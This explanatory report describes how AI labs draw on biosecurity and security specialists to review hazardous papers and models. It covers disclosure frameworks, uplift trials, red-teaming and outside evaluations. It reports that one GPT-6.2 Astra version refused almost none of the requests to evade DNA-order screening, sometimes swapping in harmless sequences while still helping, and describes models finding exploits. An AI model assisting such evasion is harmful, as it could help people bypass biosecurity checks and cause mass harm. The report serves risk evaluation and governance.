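# How AI Labs Obtain Biosecurity and Cybersecurity Expertise to Review Their Papers

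## What a hazard review is and why it needs specialists

A hazard review assesses, before publication, whether a paper, dataset, piece of code or AI model could help someone cause serious harm. AI companies publish plenty of work that needs one, such as experiments on whether chatbots help amateurs with virology, models that design proteins, and new attacks on encryption. Most of it is dual-use research, which is research meant to do good whose results could also be used to cause harm.

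The danger is often the knowledge itself. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a technical note by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, starts from the idea of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from true information becoming known. Ordinary peer review looks for mistakes, so a paper can pass it because the dangerous part is correct.

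Identifying the dangerous part of a paper requires a domain expert, someone trained in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology, biodefence, software security or cryptography. Machine-learning researchers can tell whether an experiment was sound, but few can judge whether its result would save an attacker an afternoon or five years, because that requires knowledge of laboratories or of which software banks run.

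### What reviewers look at and what they can decide

One project may release text, data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), each with different risks. In April 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, brought together 250 people to discuss how researchers should share computational biology. *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), a chapter of the proceedings, reports that some of them thought code repositories were riskier than journals, because anyone can copy the code and build on it. Others replied that most posted code is hard to run. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that developers can release weights and code at any stage, and that some skip journals and post on their own websites. When an AI lab does this, no journal editor checks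 the work before release, so if the lab does not arrange a hazard review, probably nobody will.

A lab has options between publishing a paper in full and withholding it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort the options by content, timing and audience. A lab can publish everything, or leave out the method and report the finding. It can delay publication, as in coordinated disclosure, where researchers privately report a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public. It can use controlled access, giving sensitive data, code or methods only to applicants who have passed checks and accepted conditions. Or it can withhold the work. RAND's scale runs from publishing in full, to omitting the hazardous details, to sharing only with selected people, to not doing the research at all. A lab can publish withheld work later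 but cannot undo open publication, and several people at the workshop wanted reviewers to give that difference real weight.

Hazard reviews seem to lead to cuts much more often than to rejections. According to the National Academies, the American Society for Microbiology's journals have asked authors to change manuscripts but, as of the workshop, had never rejected one over biosafety or biosecurity.

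Atanda and colleagues also assign roles in a procedure for RAND's own biosecurity research. The researchers fill in a short form before the project starts, a longer one within its first eight weeks, and both again before publication. The institute's leadership decides and has binding authority, which is the power to stop or change a release. In hard cases it can consult a board of inside and outside experts, whose authority is only advisory, so the leadership may overrule their opinion.

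The researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. For a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for instance, the recommendation is to publish without the methodology or the sensitive data. The grid is crude for unlikely catastrophes, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can land in the same band even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Atanda and colleagues recommend direct calculation in those cases. They also concede that the researchers filling in the form may not be able to answer questions about detecting misuse or tracing who did it. They accept "I don't know" as an answer, in which case someone else has to answer the question.

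### Reviewing a paper and assessing a model

A reviewer can read a whole paper but not everything a model might produce, so assessing a model requires testing it. In a pre-release assessment, people outside the team that built a model test it before it is released. In red teaming, testers deliberately look for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. Other trials measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do harm with the model than without it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its answers or switch it off after release, but nobody can recall a paper or model weights once they are published.

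Labs disclose a fair amount about their models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and reported the results, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew described how his company, EvolutionaryScale, reviews its protein models. Staff test a model on risk-relevant tasks, then outside experts judge whether it makes harm more likely or easier and whether the benefits of release outweigh the added risk. The company left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its model ESM3. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made ESM3 worse at some tasks that vaccine researchers care about.

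Labs disclose much less about how they review papers. In 2019 Google stated that it reviews research for risks of abuse before sharing it. The passage that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote lists the factors (the scale of benefit against downside, how unusual the work is, what could mitigate the risk) but no reviewers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which accompanied two papers on attacks against encryption, gave more detail. Anthropic wrote that it had consulted academics and had shown advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It did not name the academics or say who approved the release. It described the academics' job as confirming that the findings were valid, which is different from judging whether they were dangerous. Either company may have a detailed internal procedure for papers, but outsiders cannot tell from these statements.

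The idea of reviewing AI papers for danger came from older fields. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested risk assessment before publication for some AI research, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields where this was already the norm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared malicious use, and released the model in stages. Prominent researchers openly criticized the decision. That year Whittlestone and Ovadya asked who should make such decisions and who should fund the process, and urged AI researchers to work through the threats with subject experts from outside AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cautioned that the norms of computer security might not suit AI, since openness probably improves security less in AI than in software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's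 *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed panels of third-party experts and stricter requirements for riskier papers. By the time *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, appeared in 2021, one conference had rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them.

### What a biosecurity reviewer asks

The fullest recent list of questions comes from the workshop, where participants proposed criteria for computational work in biology, covering papers, data and models alike. The National Academies sort the criteria into seven groups:

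- **Societal benefit.** Would the work help with vaccines or diagnostics, or serve people whom medicine now neglects?
- **Predictive power and scope.** How accurately does the model predict properties such as toxicity, and across how many species or systems?
- **Technical capability.** Could it help make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better at escaping immunity?
- **Ease of use.** How much skill and equipment would a user need, and how readily could they turn a design on a screen into something physical?
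- **Oversight and access.** Can anyone trace who built the tool and who uses it, and is access open or managed?
- **Potential for misuse.** Does the work fit a known route to mass harm, and would it suit a lone actor with little money?
- **Disproportionate impacts.** Would the harm fall on particular groups of people?

These suggestions from participants are not binding, and some drew on a May 2024 US policy on dual-use research that the government later rescinded. Participants also did not want every project to face the full list. In several sessions, they suggested letting most work proceed and starting a deeper review only after a "yes" to a key question, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more virulent.

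The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records a shorter test of three questions, offered by Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Does the research enable a harmful capability? Could someone exploit or enhance the model without specialist knowledge? Might it inform or inspire a malicious actor? The last question is easy to overlook, because a paper can inspire a malicious actor without containing any usable instructions.

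Reviewers can't answer some questions from the manuscript alone. One participant imagined an earlier study that shows how to get from A to B and a new one that shows how to get from B to C. The new study may look harmless, and only a reviewer who knows the earlier literature will notice that the two together show how to get from A to C and ask whether that is dangerous. This problem, more than any single item on the list, makes a machine-learning team with a checklist a poor substitute for a virologist.

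### What a security reviewer asks

Security reviewers ask more concrete questions: whether the target is in use, whether someone can fix it, and what an attack would cost. Anthropic answered all three for its two cryptography papers of July 2026.

One paper presents an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message or website is authentic) that the US standards agency NIST is considering as protection against future quantum computers. The attack reduces the expected computation needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million, while the larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK is only a candidate, so nobody has to change any software. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

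The other paper presents an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a weakened version of AES with 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling. It also requires the attacker to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which no real attacker could do.

A reviewer will also want to know whether anyone has run the attack. The researchers could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, but not the AES attack. Two of them, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was right.

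### Why biology is harder to check

Security reviewers can usually test a claimed flaw on a copy of the system, and if the flaw is real, the maker can often issue a patch. Neither step is usually possible in biology. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, faced this problem when his firm and Microsoft prepared a paper on AI-redesigned proteins that slip past the screening of DNA orders. "You really can't ground-truth a lot of these," he told the workshop, speaking of reviewers' concerns. Someone would have to make the proteins to find out whether they would be good weapons, which is what the review exists to prevent. His team had started from a standard framework for software vulnerabilities, which he said was a helpful foundation but did not fully capture the risks of biological design tools.

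A biosecurity review usually relies more on expert opinion than a software review does, and experts differ in how much risk they will accept.

National Academies participants mentioned two partial substitutes for the forbidden experiment. EvolutionaryScale tests its models on harmless stand-in tasks, and Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run some risky experiments under strict controls. Another participant argued that researchers don't need certainty, and should drop a project that has a 50% chance of producing something worse than the most dangerous existing viruses rather than test it in the laboratory.

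Some security flaws cannot be fixed quickly. A break in a cryptographic scheme affects every system built on it at once, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well language models break ciphers, and engineers need years to replace schemes embedded in hardware and firmware. Replacing a scheme also does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored. US agencies have said that AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news report of December 2. A reviewer can therefore often test a claim about deployed cryptography but cannot count on a repair, and should treat publication with caution closer to a biologist's.

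### A worked example: the novice-uplift paper

Zhang and colleagues measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks that matter for biosecurity. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, others only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Of the participants with models, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

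The paper's impact statement, a short passage on the consequences of the work, raises the worry that the result could alert people to an opportunity. It calls the finding a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, meaning that the finding draws attention to how much less expertise is now needed.

They write that they left out "any operational or instructional detail that could facilitate misuse" and reported only aggregated results and their implications for oversight. Leaving out instructions doesn't remove the attention hazard, which comes from the headline number itself, so they also have to justify publishing that number. They appeal to "informed openness", citing among others the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use biology. They argue that concealing the evidence would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design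 training, access controls and rules.

The argument is reasonable, and stronger than they make it. The models in the study were already on sale, so suppressing the paper would have taken no capability away from anyone. Releasing the models created the uplift, and the review of this paper came too late to affect that decision.

Readers cannot tell whether anyone independent agreed. The impact statement names no outside reviewer. The acknowledgements thank the SecureBio and Scale AI teams, Scale's red team and engineering volunteers. The ethics appendix covers participants' privacy and the secrecy of the test questions, and otherwise refers back to the impact statement. An independent review may have taken place without being mentioned, and the project had biosecurity expertise because SecureBio staff were among the authors. But those experts were judging their own paper, and readers cannot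 see what was omitted, so they have to trust the authors that enough was removed.

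## In-house specialists and hired evaluators

AI companies get biology and security expertise from their own staff and from outside organisations that test a model for a few days or weeks. Most of what the companies publish about these experts concerns their work on models, and there is little information about their work on papers. Microsoft had Twist Bioscience as a partner on its protein paper, and Anthropic used outside academics alongside its own staff on the cryptography papers. The specialists who test models are the obvious people to review a hazardous manuscript, but whether they do so is a guess.

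### Specialists on the payroll

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model on September 1, describes internal and outside panels with experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Each expert works with the model on a scenario for a catastrophic attack, then scores the model's uplift from 0 to 4 and the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3. An uplift score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it supplied insights that few experts could. The experts generally used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals give little evidence of a model's knowledge.

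The biologists' median score for uplift was 2. Of the three chemists, two rated the model equal to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. When three people disagree that widely about the same model, the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Anthropic discusses the scores by field rather than by employer, so readers can't tell whether its own staff were more lenient than the outsiders.

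For the first time, Anthropic also asked its internal STEM Fellows to help. They received much the same instructions as the experts and tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the protocols and logistics. The fellows found they had to use their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced anything useful.

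The red teamers' feedback shows why a lab needs specialists. The model got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and treated practical obstacles as minor until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward. Machine-learning engineers would probably have rated the same plans as more dangerous than they were.

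OpenAI builds biology tests of its own. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of two that it ran on its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In Bio-Probe, the model is given a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and must estimate how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent prediction methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. It still needed outside help for Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public.

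In security, OpenAI's *path to astra* describes an internal test built on 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI chose recently disclosed flaws because it worried that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, had been trained on older ones. During the test, the model found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the maintainers. Staff who run security tests on a strong model may therefore have to handle a coordinated disclosure even if they had not planned to publish anything.

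### How Anthropic uses outside biologists

Anthropic has drawn on outside biologists since at least 2023, when it reported more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts. By 2025 it was running controlled trials. In one of them, each group had 8 to 10 people and the consultancy Deloitte did the grading.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the general design. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Groups this small can show a large effect but can't measure it precisely, and a high score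 doesn't show that a participant could carry out the plan.

Anthropic tried to test the second step in 2024, with eight people doing fairly basic procedures in a real laboratory. It found no uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so a lack of hands-on skill may be less of a barrier to novices than many people assume, though eight people are too few to settle the question. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. It also ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios.

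Several outside organisations contributed to the evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which five PhD biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included an expert in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

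Anthropic and Frontier Design Group both concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap with the specialists in this scenario. The specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Noticing such details is also a large part of a hazard reviewer's job, so the result is evidence that a generalist with a chatbot could do most of a specialist's review. The evidence is very weak because there were only five teams and the task did not involve reviewing.

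The exercise was larger for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to passages from Anthropic's report quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 16 people took part in a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one on rare earths. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

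Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data and human results for comparison, which Anthropic could not easily have assembled itself. In one of Dyno's tests, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score higher. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three quarters of them at design and 90% at prediction.

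SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic plans to drop another of SecureBio's tests, in which the model tries to get DNA designs past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The company is increasingly unsure that a good score means the designs would work in a living system. Hiring an expert to write the test doesn't remove this difficulty, which James Diggans of Twist also described for papers.

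### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 and judged that it has not crossed CB-2.

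Anthropic's reasons came mostly from the red teamers, who complained that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, occasionally misread the literature, and proposed laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these faults were probably worse in the version without safeguards, which most of the red teamers used, and that this modestly lowered its confidence. It also called its automated tests necessary but not sufficient.

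Outside critics agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but they had three main objections to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. First, Anthropic relied on the subjective judgement of a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts. Second, the RNA test may have understated the model's ability, because its allowance of a million tokens (the units in which models process text) cost about $50, while two or three hours of a specialist's time costs several hundred dollars. Third, no third party had checked the conclusion on biology, although METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had examined the model's ability to do AI research.

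The complaint about the RNA test matters least, because a bigger budget could only have raised the model's score, and Anthropic did not base its decision on a low score there. The small panel is a more serious weakness because the three chemists disagreed so widely.

The most important objection seems to be the lack of an outside check. Many outsiders contributed to the biology work by rating scenarios, running an exercise or writing tests, but Anthropic combined the results. The critics wanted, at a minimum, an assessor who could see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Anthropic writes that external testers' input contributes to its decisions about risk and launch, which is useful but doesn't tell the public whether those testers would have made the same decisions.

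Anthropic had also changed the higher threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people without meeting the new test. The new wording makes the experts' opinions more important, since only a specialist can judge whether a model meets it. The Next Web adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so.

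Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critics directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reached the same judgement on biology. The summary cites external testing to support the conclusions about AI research but mentions none for biology. In November, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody knew what score would have reached it. He doubted the method would catch a real jump in ability in advance.

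### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI let an outside organisation test its newest flagship model for biological risk and publish what it found. SecureBio, whose staff co-wrote the novice-uplift paper, has an AI team with backgrounds in virology, machine learning, software and policy. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the team tripled during 2025.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its evaluation. OpenAI granted access on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio published its own summary on December 2.

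GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers can block them. SecureBio received several versions of the model with different levels of protection. One had no biological classifiers, so only the model's own refusals remained. Another, which OpenAI calls "railfree" and does not release, had neither layer. Others had the same protections as the version for ordinary users. A tester who sees only fully protected versions learns whether the safeguards work today, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

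SecureBio tested the model's knowledge with hard questions and compared its answers with those of PhD-level experts. It also gave the model long tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. It checked whether the model refused hazardous questions and still answered harmless ones, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

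The tests showed no large jump in ability. With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, about three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology. In rebuilding published tools, the railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, in some cases beating the published results. It scored 69.8% on a task that involved evading the screening of DNA orders, compared with 72.8% for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra.

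The important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of the requests on that screening task, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every one, even with the classifiers off.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological safeguards in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, first version | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | The model's own refusals | 100% |
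| Railfree | None | 0% |
| Production, three configurations | Both layers | 100% |

In some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce the direct risk, but pointed out that the advice might still work on a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused everything.

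Ordinary users would not have encountered this failure, because the classifiers blocked every request on the task throughout the assessment. The failure still mattered because attackers sometimes bypass classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The order of events strongly suggests that SecureBio's report led to the fix, although OpenAI may already have known about the problem.

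The case also shows that a hired evaluator is well suited to measuring a model's refusal rate. The measurement is quick and hard to dispute, and OpenAI could change the rate within a week. If SecureBio had instead concluded that the model contained too much virology knowledge, OpenAI would have had no comparable fix available before November 17.

OpenAI brought in other outsiders to test the same model. Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out alone in a simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to a secure setting to use the railfree model. According to the description Turner quotes, the experts typed short, open-ended prompts, as a beginner looking for dangerous ideas might, and tried to draw out sensitive information that is not public. They concluded that the model was weak at coming up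 with creative or novel threats. OpenAI published that conclusion but withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

### Hired security evaluators

Security firms do similar work on hacking. One of them, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI and describes the design and results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each has a goal that the testers can verify, such as running code on the target. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or indicate a route to the goal, so the model may have to discover an unknown vulnerability.

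GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and the later GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Irregular had sorted the challenges beforehand by how hard it expected them to be. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty predictions can't be very accurate for AI models, and the labels deserve less weight than the overall count.

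Another test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry an attack through many stages and recover from setbacks. The average success rate on it rose from 27% to 59%. In the last test, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short exercises at least once. It succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time in evasion, compared with 51% for the older model.

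The model also found several real vulnerabilities. One would let an attacker run commands on servers that use a popular open-source database. Another affected the JavaScript engine of a common browser, though Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. A third let a phone app alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular was reporting the flaws to those responsible and left out the technical details because some of the flaws were probably still present in working systems. The people who tested the model therefore also reviewed the hazards of publishing the results.

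Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reported that in what it called expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system, the model found unknown flaws and built a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's sandbox. The two accounts may not conflict, since the experts may have guided the model more closely or the targets may have differed. But a company that had only Irregular's result would have estimated the danger as lower.

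### Staff and contractors compared

Staff can start testing earlier than hired evaluators. Anthropic tests successive versions of a model during training, whereas SecureBio first saw GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. SecureBio found the missing refusals in the first few days, which left time for a repair and a second test. If it had raised the problem only in its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to respond or would have had to delay the launch. Timing should be less of a problem for papers, because a reviewer can read a manuscript in a day or two and a paper seldom has a launch date that many customers are waiting for.

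In principle, staff can also see everything, while contractors see only what the company chooses to show them. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with no biological safeguards, which is close to the most access an evaluator of misuse could want. Other evaluators may get less. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, which urges policymakers to give outside testers better access, notes that access varies between developers and that companies often set the scope of the testing themselves.

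SecureBio has published its working terms, which build on AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments. It asks for versions of models without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

Contractors know more about other companies' models and about how a model compares with its predecessors. SecureBio could tell that a 2.1% refusal rate was abnormal because it had tested earlier OpenAI models on the same task. OpenAI's staff could have compared the model with their own older ones, but would have found it harder to compare it with Anthropic's. To keep such comparisons reliable, SecureBio hides a set of questions from all developers and reports only overall scores so that companies cannot train their models towards particular answers.

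Companies' scores aren't always comparable, even on the same test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, while Irregular reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the gap may be weak evidence of which model is better at hacking.

An expert's freedom to publish depends more on the contract than on who employs them. SecureBio writes its own report and publishes it when disclosure is appropriate. The developer sees a draft and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but cannot have bad results taken out. SecureBio also withholds anything that would be hazardous to publish. To decide what is hazardous, it uses its own list of questions that a safe model should refuse, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. It is one of the few organisations in this field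 with a published rule for reviewing its own papers.

The public sees much less of other outside experts' views. Anthropic's report includes only scores from the people on its panels, without their names. OpenAI quoted the verdict from the two pandemic scientists' report but did not publish the rest.

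## Academic experts consulted on particular papers and models

Developers also ask academics for help with a single paper or model, and have publicly described doing so in three cases. EvolutionaryScale had outside experts review its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, took academic advice on its Evo genome models, which its scientists later used for a paper on AI-designed viruses. The evidence on Evo concerns both a model and a paper. Anthropic asked academics to check its two cryptography papers.

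### The outside review of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale grew out of a team that built an early language model for proteins at Meta in 2019 and left the company in April 2023. Such a model learns from the sequences of natural proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. EvolutionaryScale introduced its new model in a June 2024 post, *ESM3*, and reported using it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of its nearest known relative. A model that can design a working protein so unlike any in nature might also help someone design a harmful one. The company planned to publish the weights and code of a small version, which it could not withdraw once they were released.

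EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3 with a Responsible Development Framework, in which it promised to evaluate its models' risks before public deployment, adopt guardrails, communicate benefits and risks, and keep governments and civil society informed. The published list doesn't mention outside reviewers, but Nick Sofroniew told the 2025 workshop that the framework requires evaluation both inside the company and with the wider scientific community. His account is in the full proceedings, the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

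The company's own staff tested how well the model interpreted protein sequences, predicted structures, predicted how well a variant would function, and designed new proteins. They focused particularly on viral proteins and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as threats to health or farming. They also examined how much precautions such as leaving out training data would reduce the risk.

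The outside experts' criteria included benefits of wide access, such as faster research and better preparation for outbreaks, so a reviewer had to consider these as well as the risks. The experts agreed fairly easily, unlike the reviewers of the paper by Twist and Microsoft.

The framework's precautions included offering the model only through the company's own servers, blocking certain sequences, admitting only vetted partners and releasing the model in stages. For the open version, the company instead removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the select-agent list, according to EvolutionaryScale's *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the technical description that accompanies the download. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

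Sofroniew's account leaves out the reviewers' names, how many there were and when they did the work. It also leaves unclear whether they used the model themselves or read the results of the company's tests.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers caused the company to remove the viral data. Developers remove data before training, so reviewers who saw a finished model could only have approved the filter or asked the company to retrain it. Since staff were already studying the effect of leaving data out, the company may well have chosen the filter first and then asked the reviewers whether it was enough.

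The filter made the open version of ESM3 less useful to virologists because it worsened performance on tasks such as predicting viral fitness, which is roughly how well a variant of a virus survives and spreads. Public health has benefited from such predictions. In the ESM3 announcement, EvolutionaryScale points out that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to coronavirus data and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Sofroniew described the approach as cautious and said the company would keep considering whether to include the filtered sequences in future models.

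Removing the data was probably right for a model whose weights anyone can download. It would be a blunt precaution for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company could give vetted virologists access to a complete version.

Anthony Gitter told the same workshop that developers should consult a broad group of outside experts before releasing a model, and use their advice to write a pre-release questionnaire. The ESM3 case suggests consulting them before training, when the data is still easy to change.

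### Evo and the AI-designed viruses

The Evo models apply the same idea to DNA. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the first one warned that a model able to recognise which genetic sequences work well could help find drug targets but also help someone develop harmful microbes. They called for scientists, security experts and policymakers to discuss how to prevent misuse. Three people who wrote that article had also worked on the Evo paper, so the project had some governance expertise among its own authors.

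Its successor, Evo 2, was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), published with the model that February, announced the release of the training data, code and weights. The team had therefore taken its main precaution before training, by leaving out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi. It kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. It also made sure the model gave no productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

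The announcement credits one academic, Tina Hernandez-Boussard, with help on safety. She is a professor of medicine at Stanford and a co-author of the Evo 2 paper, and she and members of her laboratory assisted the team with "responsible development and deployment". Her group may have improved the safeguards a good deal, but as a co-author she can't give an independent opinion on whether to release the project. Arc doesn't say what her group examined, when it joined or whether it objected to anything.

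The exclusion weakened the model where the team intended. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on how to govern such models before release, notes that Evo 2 became worse at modelling human virus sequences and at making predictions about them.

The next Evo project, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), reported the first complete genomes designed by generative AI. The template was ΦX174, a well-studied bacteriophage with 11 genes. Evo produced about 700,000 candidate genomes, according to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times. The team made 285 of them, and 16 yielded working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses overcame two strains of bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses failed. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics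 no longer cure.

The experiment itself posed little danger. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes harmless bacterial hosts, dedicated safety cabinets and equipment that never left the containment area. All 16 viruses infected the intended strain of *E. coli* and one related strain, but none grew on the six other strains the team tested.

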